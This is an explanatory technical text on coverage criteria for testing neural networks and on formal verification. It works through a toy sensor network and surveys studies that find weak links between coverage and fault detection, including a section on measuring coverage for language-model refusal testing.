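- Neuron boundary coverage counts the neurons that some test pushes above highₙ and those that some test pushes below lowₙ, and divides the sum by twice the number of neurons.
- Strong neuron activation coverage is the share of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ.

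Suppose h₁ ranged from 0 to 0.6 on the sensor network's training data, and k is 3. The readings (0.6, 0.5) give h₁ = 0.1, in the lowest section, and (0.8, 0.7) give 0.5, in the highest. The middle section remains uncovered. The readings (1, 1) give h₁ = 1, in the upper corner-case region. No input can reach the lower corner-case region, because ReLU never outputs less than zero. If a network had only ReLU neurons with a training minimum of zero, its boundary coverage could never exceed 50%. Rescaling a neuron does not affect any of these criteria, because its interval scales by the same factor.

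Ma and colleagues also define two criteria that compare neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. The other criterion counts top-k neuron patterns, the different combinations of these neurons across all layers. Rescaling does affect these criteria. On the input (0.8, 0.4), h₂ is the most active hidden neuron at 0.4, ahead of h₁ at 0.2, but in the rescaled network h₁ is 2 and is the most active.

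In three small digit classifiers, the 10,000 standard test images covered between 64.5% and 70.4% of the sections with k = 1,000, and under 40% with k = 10,000. On ImageNet, 5,000 images covered 13.5% of the 10,000 sections per neuron in one large network and 22.8% in another. These percentages depend heavily on the size of the suite, because each input lands in at most one section per neuron. With 10,000 sections per neuron, 5,000 images could not have covered more than 50%. The pattern count, by contrast, was too easy to increase. With k = 1, the 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns, so nearly every image counted as new.

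When Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to the test images, coverage generally rose. In one ImageNet network, boundary coverage went from 4.1% to 11.5%. They infer that a suite with higher coverage may have a better chance of revealing defects. However, each combined suite was twice as large as the original, and adding inputs can raise coverage but never lower it, so some of the increase may be due to size alone.

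### Distance from the training data

Boundary coverage counts an activation just above highₙ the same as one far above it. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) instead measure how far an input's activations are from those the training data produced. They collect the activations of the chosen neurons into a vector, the activation trace, and define the surprise of an input in two ways.

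Likelihood-based surprise is −log f(x), where f(x) estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. The estimate, called kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every training trace and averages them. Distance-based surprise applies to classifiers and is a ratio:

DSA(x) = distₐ / dist_b

Here distₐ is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. A high ratio means the input is far from its predicted class compared with the gap between classes.

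Suppose the sensor network's training data were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with hidden traces (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The readings (1, 0.8) produce the trace (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the answer "agree". This trace is 0.283 from the nearest "agree" trace, (1, 0, 0), which is itself 1.414 from the nearest "disagree" trace. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a surprise of 0.2. The readings (0.5, 0.5) activate no hidden neuron, so they add nothing to neuron coverage, but their trace (0, 0, 0) is a distance of 1 from (1, 0, 0), which gives a surprise of 0.707.

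Surprise coverage divides the range from zero to a chosen maximum into equal buckets and measures the share that the suite reaches. With a maximum of 2 and four buckets, the two inputs above fall into different buckets, so they cover 50%. The maximum is necessary because surprise has no upper limit, and a very surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

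Kim and colleagues found that networks were less accurate on more surprising test images. They also trained simple classifiers to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images using only distance-based surprise. These classifiers scored between 97.0% and 99.4% for a digit network, depending on the attack, and between 71.7% and 92.8% for a network trained on small colour photographs, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The scores depended strongly on the choice of layer. With likelihood-based surprise in the digit network's last hidden layer, the score for one attack was 38%, worse than guessing, because its adversarial examples were less surprising than genuine test images.

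Kim and colleagues could not compute likelihood-based surprise over all neurons, so they used one layer at a time and dropped neurons whose activations barely varied. Distance-based surprise compares every new input with the stored training traces. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that this took more than 12 hours for one ImageNet test suite, while faster criteria took minutes. A later variant uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much neurons usually vary and how they vary together. This variant avoids the repeated comparisons but stores a covariance matrix for each class. For 1,000 classes and the 27,560 neurons that Yuan and colleagues counted in one network, the matrices would hold about 760 billion numbers.

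### Spread and correlation

Yuan and colleagues object that all these criteria turn continuous activations into discrete states, and that most treat neurons as independent when the neurons of a layer work together. Their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage or NLC, measures how widely a layer's activations spread over the test suite and how strongly they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it uses the covariance matrix, which has each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere:

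NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

On the suite (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each hidden neuron of the sensor network has a variance of 2/9, and each pair of neurons has a covariance of −1/9. The absolute values of the nine entries add up to 12/9, and dividing by 9 gives an NLC of about 0.148. Adding (0.5, 0.5) would lower the NLC to 0.104, because an input that activates no hidden neuron moves the averages towards zero. Yuan and colleagues update the value only when it increases, so this input would leave the recorded NLC unchanged, although it ranked well above (1, 0.8) on distance-based surprise.

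NLC needs no threshold, number of sections or other setting, and a program can update it without revisiting earlier inputs. However, it has no fixed maximum and depends on the scale of the neurons. Making h₁ ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller raises the NLC of the same three tests from 0.148 to 3.04 without changing what the network computes. An NLC value is therefore meaningful only when compared with the values for other suites on the same parameters.

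### MC/DC and pairs of neurons

Even correlated activations do not show whether one neuron affects another. Engineers have a criterion for the corresponding question about ordinary programs, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, explain it with the decision

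((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

The decision has three conditions. MC/DC requires tests in which each condition is both true and false, and in which each one changes the decision on its own. Four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

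Tests 1 and 2 together already give every condition and the decision both values. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. The decision changes within each of these pairs. Testing every combination would take eight tests.

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its pre-activation is zero or more and negative otherwise. Two inputs sign-sign cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons change sign from one input to the other while all other neurons in the earlier layer keep theirs. Sign-sign coverage is the share of neuron pairs that are covered by two inputs in the test suite.

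The sensor network has three pairs, one for each hidden neuron and the output. If the sign of y counts as the output's sign, two inputs cover the pair of h₁ and y:

| Readings | Pre-activations of h₁, h₂, h₃ | Signs | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05) | −0.05, 0.85, −0.85 | −, +, − | −0.35 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 | +, +, − | 1.9 |

Only h₁ switches on, and the answer changes from "disagree" to "agree". Sun and colleagues take a covered pair as evidence that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one. But h₁ did not cause the change here, since y is still 0.3 ("agree") if h₁ is set to zero on (1, 0.8). The answer changed because h₂ fell from 0.85 to 0.2. Unlike a true-or-false condition in a program, a neuron can keep its sign while its activation changes a lot.

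Almost no inputs can cover the other two pairs. The pre-activations of h₂ and h₃ are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so when one neuron switches on, the other switches off. The exception is when x₁ = x₂, because both pre-activations are then zero, which counts as positive. From (0.3, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.8), for example, only h₂ changes sign and y falls from 0.5 to −0.2, so the pair of h₂ and y counts as covered. But the activation of h₂ is zero on both inputs, and the whole change in y comes from h₃.

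Three related criteria deal with changes in value. They rely on a function, chosen by the tester, that decides which changes are large enough to matter:

- Value-sign coverage requires a large change in the earlier neuron and a change of sign in the later one, with no change of sign in the earlier layer.
- Sign-value coverage requires the earlier neuron alone to change sign, and the later one to change a lot in value but not in sign.
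- Value-value coverage requires large changes in both neurons and no changes of sign.

Value-sign coverage can capture the influence of h₂. Between (0.8, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2), h₂ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and y rises from −0.2 to 0.2, but no hidden neuron changes sign.

Sun and colleagues prove that any suite with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage. The reverse is false, since two inputs give the sensor network full neuron coverage but not full sign-sign coverage. Sun and colleagues find suitable pairs of inputs with a linear programming solver, which works because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron changes sign. The solver looks for the closest input that meets the requirement, and each search took under a second on small networks. On ten digit classifiers, the method reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs contained adversarial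 examples.

The number of pairs grows with the product of the sizes of adjacent layers. For a large ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues replaced single neurons with groups and sampled 2,000 pairs of groups. Yuan and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments because they found it computationally infeasible on modern networks.

### Criteria that use weights and gradients

To reduce the number of pairs, Sun and colleagues keep only the ten incoming connections with the largest absolute weights for each later neuron, and report similar coverage and similar shares of adversarial examples. This assumes that a large weight means a large influence, but rescaling can change which weights are largest. In the sensor network, the outgoing weight of h₁ is 2, the largest of the three, but rescaling h₁ to be ten times larger reduces that weight to 0.2, the smallest.

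Multiplying a weight by the activation that passes through it avoids this problem. Contribution coverage, the criterion used by the DeepCon method, computes this product for each connection and reports the share of products that exceed a threshold, according to Guo and colleagues. The contribution of h₁ to y on (1, 1) is 2 in both the original and the rescaled network. The contributions of h₂ and h₃ are never positive, so a positive threshold would miss them unless the tester compares absolute values.

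Guo and colleagues describe other criteria that use information passed backward from the output. Neuron path coverage uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output score backward among the neurons that contributed to it. The criterion then links the most important neurons of successive layers into paths. One version counts the different paths the tests follow, and another measures how thoroughly the tests vary the activations along each path. Gradient vector coverage records a vector for each input, made up of the gradients for the weights leading into the output layer, and counts the input as new if its vector is far enough from all earlier ones.

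### The criteria compared

Guo and colleagues sort the criteria for feedforward networks by the part of the network that they measure. Of the criteria in their survey, 33.3% measure single neurons, 27.1% measure layers, 35.4% measure paths across several layers and 4.2% measure connections between adjacent layers. Sign-sign coverage and surprise coverage are both path criteria in this scheme, though they have little in common beyond involving more than one layer. In practice, the criteria differ in what a tester needs and how much computation they take.

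| Criterion | What it counts | Internals needed | Training data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neurons above a threshold | activations | no | low |
| k-multisection | sections of each neuron's training range | activations | yes | low after one pass over the training data |
| Boundary, strong activation | neurons outside their training range | activations | yes | low after one pass over the training data |
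| Top-k coverage | neurons among the k most active in their layer | activations | no | low |
| Top-k patterns | combinations of these neurons | activations | no | grows with each new pattern |
| Surprise, distance-based | buckets of distance from training traces | activations | yes | high: compares each input with the training traces |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis | buckets of distance from each class's distribution | activations | yes | high memory use with many classes |
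| NLC | spread and correlation within layers | activations | optional | one matrix per layer |
| Sign-sign | pairs of neurons that change sign together | signs of pre-activations | no | high: compares pairs of inputs for pairs of neurons |
| Contribution coverage | connections with large contributions | activations, weights | no | one product per connection |
| Neuron path coverage | paths of important neurons | activations, weights, gradients | yes | a backward calculation per input |

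Researchers designed most of these criteria for image classifiers. Guo and colleagues' survey of 89 studies published up to April 2025 lists only one criterion made for transformers, Mask Neuron Coverage. This criterion resembles k-multisection coverage but applies to the vectors of individual tokens and the attention weights between pairs of tokens. It leaves out tokens and pairs that matter little.

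Applying the older criteria to a large language model raises problems of size and definition. For the MLPs of Qwen3.8-27B, NLC would need a matrix of about 303 million entries for each layer, or 19.4 billion entries in total, compared with the model's 27 billion parameters. Neuron coverage is practical to compute, but its threshold isn't meaningful for gated neurons because the sign of their activations is arbitrary. The same neuron can count as covered in one copy of a model and uncovered in another copy that behaves identically.

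## Does higher coverage mean a better-tested network?

The case for coverage criteria rests on an analogy with ordinary software, in which, according to *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), tests that run more statements are more likely to find a problem in the code. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's faults sit in particular internal states, as a program's faults sit in particular lines.
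2. A coverage score measures how many of those states a test suite reaches.
3. So a suite with higher coverage finds more faults.

The sensor network is enough to test the premises, but the conclusion is about real networks and test suites. Researchers have been checking that conclusion since 2019.

### A fault that full coverage misses

Together, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) activate all three hidden neurons of the sensor network, and the network classifies all three inputs correctly. On the readings (1, 0.4), however, the hidden activations are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so y = 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.7. The network outputs "agree" although the readings differ by 0.6.

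The network gives a false "agree" in two triangular regions that together make up a twelfth of the square of possible readings. A tester who tried 30 random pairs of readings would have a 93% chance of finding the error, while three inputs can achieve full neuron coverage and miss both regions.

The fault in this network is the outgoing weight of h₁. If it were 0 instead of 2, y would be 0.5 minus the difference between the readings, and every answer would be right. The input (1, 1) activates h₁ and so uses the faulty weight, but the two readings agree, so the extra 2 added to y doesn't make the answer wrong. A test must therefore reach the fault to find it, but reaching it isn't enough. The same is true of ordinary software, where a test can run a faulty line without producing a wrong result.

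Finer criteria do not help here. As the two readings rise together from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), h₁ goes through its whole range from 0 to 1 while the other two neurons stay off. Readings of the form (a, 0) do the same for h₂, and readings of the form (0, a) for h₃. The network is right on all of these inputs, so a suite of them can reach every section of every neuron's range, however narrow, without producing an error. Counting combinations of active neurons does not help either. The readings (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.4) both switch on h₁ and h₂ and leave h₃ off, but the network is right on the first and wrong on the second.

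Real networks can also reach full coverage with most of their errors undiscovered. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with only two inputs at a threshold of zero. Most inputs activated all its neurons. Further searching after full coverage
 turned up many errors.

### One function, several coverage scores

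Coverage with a positive threshold depends partly on the arbitrary scale of each neuron, whereas the second premise assumes that it depends only on what the tests exercise. Suppose h₁ is ten times smaller and its outgoing weight ten times larger, so that the network computes the same function. The activation of h₁ on (1, 1) is then 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.5 the coverage of the suite (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) falls from 3/3 to 2/3.

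DeepXplore scales the activations of each layer to run from 0 to 1 on every input, which fixes the problem for this suite. On (1, 1), h₁ is the only active neuron in its layer, so its scaled activation is 1 whatever its original size. The scaling fails when another neuron is active at the same time. On (1, 0.4), the original network's activations of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 become 0.67, 1 and 0, so h₁ passes the threshold. In the shrunken network, 0.04, 0.6 and 0 become 0.07, 1 and 0, so h₁ does not pass.

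| Test suite | Scaling by layer | Coverage, original network | Coverage, h₁ ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | no | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | yes | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.4) | no | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.4) | yes | 3/3 | 2/3 |

The suite that contains (1, 0.4) is the only one of the two that exposes the fault, and it never has the higher score.

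A developer who had to meet a target of 95% unscaled coverage at a threshold of 0.5 could multiply the activations of every ReLU neuron by a large factor, divide the outgoing weights to compensate, and reach nearly the same score as at a threshold of zero without running another test. A threshold of zero prevents this, but full coverage can then take very little testing, as it did for LeNet-1. Criteria based on each neuron's range in training also prevent it, but their scores depend on the training data used to set the range.

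### Does coverage track the errors found?

A coverage criterion with weak foundations might still work in practice. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this most directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, of which six classify images and two steer a car. Every suite had 100 images, so suite size could not affect the comparison.

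To vary the coverage, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard methods for altering images until a network gets them wrong, and added a term that rewards an even spread of activation across a layer. Giving this term more weight makes more neurons pass the threshold. They then correlated each suite's neuron coverage with the share of its images that the network got wrong. Using eight networks, two methods and four thresholds gave them 64 correlations, and they counted 0.7 or more as strong.

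Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Both came from the same digit classifier and the same method, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of zero, the correlation for that classifier and method was −0.67. A tester would therefore have to know the right threshold in advance to use the correlation.

The experiment is good evidence that higher coverage doesn't reliably go with a better suite, but weaker evidence that coverage itself makes a suite worse. Most of the 33 negative results are weak, and only one is beyond −0.7. Some are also to be expected, because the search has to cause errors and spread activation at once, and putting more weight on spreading activation leaves less for causing errors. The average share of successful attacks fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight.

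Pursuing coverage had other drawbacks. Of 64 correlations between coverage and automatic measures of how natural the images looked, 44 were negative and one was strongly positive. Raising coverage also tended to push the networks' answers towards certain classes, because some classes activate more neurons than others.

Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and draw no conclusion about causes. They warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but do not call it useless.

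### Surprise coverage and the later studies

Guo and colleagues review 19 empirical studies of coverage published between 2019 and May 2025. In one of the earliest, Li and colleagues suggest that the high-coverage test suites in the first papers found many errors mainly because their makers had used methods designed to cause errors. On natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the misclassification rate.

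Surprise coverage, which measures how far a test's activations lie from those of the training data, has done better than neuron criteria. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020) examined seven criteria on nine pairs of dataset and network. Criteria that count parts of the network generally did not track a suite's ability to reveal errors, while those that compare the network's behaviour on test and training data did so for more than half of the pairs. According to Guo and colleagues, the later journal version compared suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples, and surprise coverage rose with the share. In a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, surprise coverage was also the better indicator of natural errors. Testing inputs in order of distance-based surprise revealed errors sooner than ordering them by neuron criteria.

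The sensor network shows why surprise is useful but fallible. With (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) as training data, the faulty input (1, 0.4) has a distance-based surprise of 0.6. Two inputs that the network gets right, (1, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), score 0.2 and 0.707. A tester who starts with the most surprising inputs would find the fault soon, but only after checking at least one input that the network gets right.

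Guo and colleagues' review also reports weaknesses in surprise coverage. Jahangirova and colleagues compared it with mutation testing, in which testers make altered copies of a network and check how many the suite distinguishes from the original. Mutation testing was more sensitive to errors than either surprise or neuron coverage. Surprise coverage also had only a limited correlation with variety, measured as the number of classes in a suite, whereas neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of classes, particularly when the suite had few. No early criterion was good at both revealing errors and measuring variety.

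A tester may not need the network's internals to choose inputs. Two studies in the review, one on which inputs to test first and the other on which to retrain on, found that uncertainty measures did better than coverage. These measures need only the network's output scores. But Wang and colleagues found that distance-based surprise, which uses activations, did better than uncertainty measures, so whether activations add anything to output scores remains open.

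*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found weak correlations between coverage and several indicators of robustness, such as how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Some researchers had hoped that coverage would at least reflect the quality of the network. Later work found that adding coverage-raising inputs to the training data did not necessarily make a network more robust, and another study found no strong positive link between coverage and fairness.

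The error counts may be unreliable. Riccio and colleagues checked the inputs that several test generators produced, partly with human judges, and found that the generators frequently failed to preserve the correct label. If an altered picture of a 3 looks like an 8, the test wrongly counts the answer "8" as an error. Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided labels by checking whether outputs stayed consistent under known changes to the input. They found some correlations with coverage, but these did not hold across datasets, suite sizes and kinds of change.

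### Coverage in language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied seven criteria to transformer language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a text. Averaging keeps the computation manageable but can hide a neuron that is strongly active on only one token.

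Their main experiment separates the effect of adversarial examples on coverage from the effect of a larger suite, which Ma and colleagues had not done. Ren and colleagues built three sets of 5,000 texts:

- texts that the model classified correctly
- copies with small changes to letters or words that left the model's answer the same
- copies with similar changes that made the model's answer wrong

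Adding the harmless copies to the originals raised coverage nearly as much as adding the erroneous ones. In decoder-only models such as Llama 2, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless copies and by 22.1 with the erroneous ones. Ren and colleagues put the average advantage of erroneous copies across all criteria and models at 0.32%, though the differences they tabulate average about 0.23 percentage points. The largest difference was in decoder-only models, where neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with erroneous copies and by 1.9 with harmless ones. Many of the differences are statistically significant, but they are too small for a tester to judge from them whether a suite contains errors.

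Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a suite of 5,000 different texts with two repetitive suites made of altered copies of a small sample. One repetitive suite was the same size as the original suite and the other was larger. A criterion passed if the varied suite scored highest and the larger repetitive suite came second. On classification tasks, 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model passed, as did 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Some failures came from low thresholds, at which even the repetitive suites covered almost every neuron of BERT. Others came from NLC, the criterion based on spread and correlation. In the version of NLC whose value can only increase, the score also depends on the order of the inputs.

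In a similar test of class balance, 30 of 33 combinations ranked the suites in the expected order: 5,000 texts from two classes, then 5,000 from one class, then 2,500 from one class. Ranking the second suite above the third is easy, because more texts of the same kind usually cover more. The comparison between the first two is the informative one because they are the same size.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. Their program altered texts at random and kept those that raised coverage as starting points for further changes. The results for 10,000 altered texts were:

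| Guidance | Errors found | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| none (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 percentage points |
| boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 percentage points |
| strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 percentage points |
| all three | 2,045 | 4.56 percentage points |

Ren and colleagues give the gain from guidance as 4.56% in their abstract and 3.35% in their introduction. Their results support the first figure, as the difference in percentage points between the combined search and the random one. In relative terms, the combined search found 29% more errors. It took about 265 seconds, but they give no time for the random search, so it is unclear whether random changes would have found as many errors if they had run for as long.

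### Counting safety-related directions

If most neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour under test, counting all of them mainly adds noise. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose criteria for one particular purpose, testing whether a language model refuses harmful requests. They count directions in a layer's activations (weighted combinations of many activations) instead of neurons. The method has four steps:

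1. Run a calibration set of 100 harmful requests, balanced across categories, through the model and record its internal state h(x) at several middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions v₁ to v₆₄ along which these states vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
3. For each test prompt x, compute fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀), where μ₀ is the average state over the calibration set. This measures how far the prompt lies along direction j.
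4. Count a direction as covered if fⱼ(x) exceeds a threshold for at least one prompt in the suite.

Five other criteria count things like pairs of directions that are active together and clusters of similar prompts. Wei and colleagues compare the average of all six with the average of five neuron-level criteria on three models of about 7 billion parameters each.

RACC's clearest advantage is that harmless prompts barely affect it. Adding them to a suite from SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests, raised the RACC average by 0.76% and the average for the neuron criteria by 21.56%. RACC was also more sensitive to variety. When suites of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, the RACC average rose by 52% and the neuron average by 1%.

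The evidence on successful jailbreaks is less clear. Adding them to the SorryBench suite raised average coverage by 9.60% under the neuron criteria and 7.67% under RACC. Adding the same number of ordinary harmful requests instead raised it by 8.75% and 5.82%. The success of the attacks therefore accounts for a modest difference in both cases, 0.85 percentage points for the neuron criteria and 1.85 for RACC.

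In a more practical test, half the prompts in a pool were harmless or reworded, and each method selected half of the pool. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts chosen with RACC were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. Random selection would give about 50%. The neuron criteria did worse because they favoured the harmless prompts, which activated new neurons.

RACC scores depend on the calibration set. Wei and colleagues derived directions from two categories of harm, then scored suites from the same two categories, from one of them plus a new one, and from two new ones. The average score was 10% lower for the partly matching suite and 25% lower for the suite with no overlap. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it is meant to measure. It also means that a suite can score low because it tests a kind of harm missing from the calibration set. The size of the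 set matters too. In a trial on one model with 10 calibration requests instead of 100, reworded duplicates raised the average score slightly more than successful jailbreaks did. With 20 requests, the expected order mostly returned.

The directions may not represent harmfulness either, because the method picks out whatever varies most among harmful requests, which may be their topic. In one of Wei and colleagues' case studies, an innocent question about protecting user data scored higher than any other prompt for pairs of active directions.

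Scale is a problem here too. With the default threshold of 5, the initial SorryBench suite covered 53% of the directions in Vicuna and 99% in Qwen 2.5, where coverage had almost no room to rise. Wei and colleagues offer a variant that sets the thresholds from the calibration data, which makes the choice of that data even more important. They acknowledge that they tested no model above 13 billion parameters and mostly used artificially constructed suites.

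### What defenders of coverage can reply

Code coverage is also a weak predictor of fault detection. Harel-Canada and colleagues make this comparison themselves, citing a study of ordinary software that found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection once it controlled for the size of the test suite. Code coverage remains in wide use anyway, so this is a fair reply to critics of neuron coverage. But the original argument for neuron coverage was that covering more code finds more faults, and defending it this way gives up the main reason to expect the same of neural networks.

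Coverage can be defended more modestly as a description of a test suite instead of a measure of its quality. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports several criteria side by side, so that testers can compare them and inspect a model's internals. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a varied set of inputs when there is only enough money to label some of them. Neither use requires coverage to predict errors, and the results on variety support using it to choose inputs.

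Low coverage can be informative even where high coverage is not. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 standard test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers, at the threshold they used. For ReLU neurons and a threshold of zero, an uncovered neuron outputs 0 on every test, so the tests provide no evidence about its outgoing weights. Suppose a suite for the sensor network contains only (1, 0) and (1, 1). Neuron h₃ is off on both, so its outgoing weight could be 5 instead of −1 and both tests would still pass. On (0, 1), y would then be 5.5, a false "agree". The coverage report would identify h₃ as the neuron to examine.

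The gated neurons in many current language models are almost never exactly zero, so a coverage report on them has no equally clear sign that a neuron went untested. Mixture-of-experts models do have a clear sign for whole MLPs. If the router never selects one of a layer's MLPs during a test run, the tests have not used any of its weights.

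## Proving bounds on activations and outputs

A coverage score, however high, describes only the inputs that someone has run. Even a small region of inputs contains infinitely many, so a tester can only sample it. An analyst can use the weights and biases to calculate what the network does on the whole region at once. Such a calculation is a mathematical proof, and producing one is called formal verification.

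### Intervals in place of numbers

The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1, and x₂ between 0 and 0.1. These readings always differ by at least 0.8, so the sensor network should output "disagree". The method finds the lowest possible value of a weighted sum by using the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest possible value, and ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

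| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0.8 | 1 |
| x₂ − x₁ | −1 | −0.8 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0.5 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −0.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 − 0 = −0.1 |

Since y can't exceed −0.1, the network outputs "disagree" for every input in the box. Unlike some coverage scores, this bound stays the same when someone rescales a neuron.

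The method fails on a slightly larger box, with x₁ between 0.85 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.15. Here h₁ can reach 0.15 and h₂ can fall to 0.7, so the upper bound on y is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.1. This bound doesn't prove that y is negative, although the true maximum is −0.05. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic combines values of h₁ and h₂ that never occur together. The value h₁ = 0.15 occurs only at (1, 0.15), where h₂ is 0.85, and h₂ = 0.7 occurs only at (0.85, 0.15), where h₁ is 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem and note that it can make the calculated range of a complex function far too wide.

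### Splitting into cases

A better calculation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Throughout the larger box, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and h₃ is zero. Only h₁ can be either on or off, which leaves two cases:

- If h₁ is active, y = 0.5 + 2·(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3·x₂ − 1.5, which is at most −0.05.
- If h₁ is inactive, y = 0.5 − x₁ + x₂, which is at most −0.2.

Both values are negative, so the network outputs "disagree" on the whole box. The split helps because a ReLU network is a single linear formula once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, and in this formula the x₁ terms from h₁ and h₂ partly cancel. Intervals alone would not have been enough even after splitting, because an active h₁ still ranges from 0 to 0.15 and the upper bound is still 0.1.

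The same approach can check the network's entire task, which requires y to be at most 0 whenever the readings differ by 0.5 or more. When h₁ and h₂ are active, x₁ + 3·x₂ − 1.5 is largest at (1, 0.5), where y is 1. This is a false "agree" in the region that a suite with full neuron coverage missed. Correcting the outgoing weight of h₁ to 0 leaves only two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁, and the same check then proves the network correct on every possible input.

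### Specifications, soundness and completeness

The precise statement to be proved about a network is called a specification. It consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The network satisfies the specification if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. A common specification is local robustness, which requires every input within a distance δ of a given input x to receive the same label as x.

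A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". Researchers classify verifiers by soundness and completeness. Szász and colleagues define a verifier as sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the specification holds.

Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the larger box showed. Searching for a counterexample and answering "true" if none is found is complete but unsound, and so is using ordinary testing as a guarantee. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete.

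### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Every ReLU neuron that can be on or off doubles the number of possible cases. For 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced the number of cases by splitting only when necessary. Their algorithm looks for an input that violates the specification:

1. Represent each neuron by two variables, one for its pre-activation and one for its activation, and write the weighted sums as linear equations.
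2. Solve the equations with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, without yet requiring that each activation equals max(0, pre-activation).
3. Pick a neuron that breaks this requirement and correct one of its two variables. If this pushes other variables outside their permitted ranges, correct those as well.
4. If the same neuron has needed five corrections, split it into an active and an inactive case.
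5. Tighten the bounds on all variables along the way, which often settles the state of other neurons without a split.

The search ends when it finds a counterexample or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the specification. After the search split on about a tenth of the neurons, the tightened bounds often determined the states of all the others.

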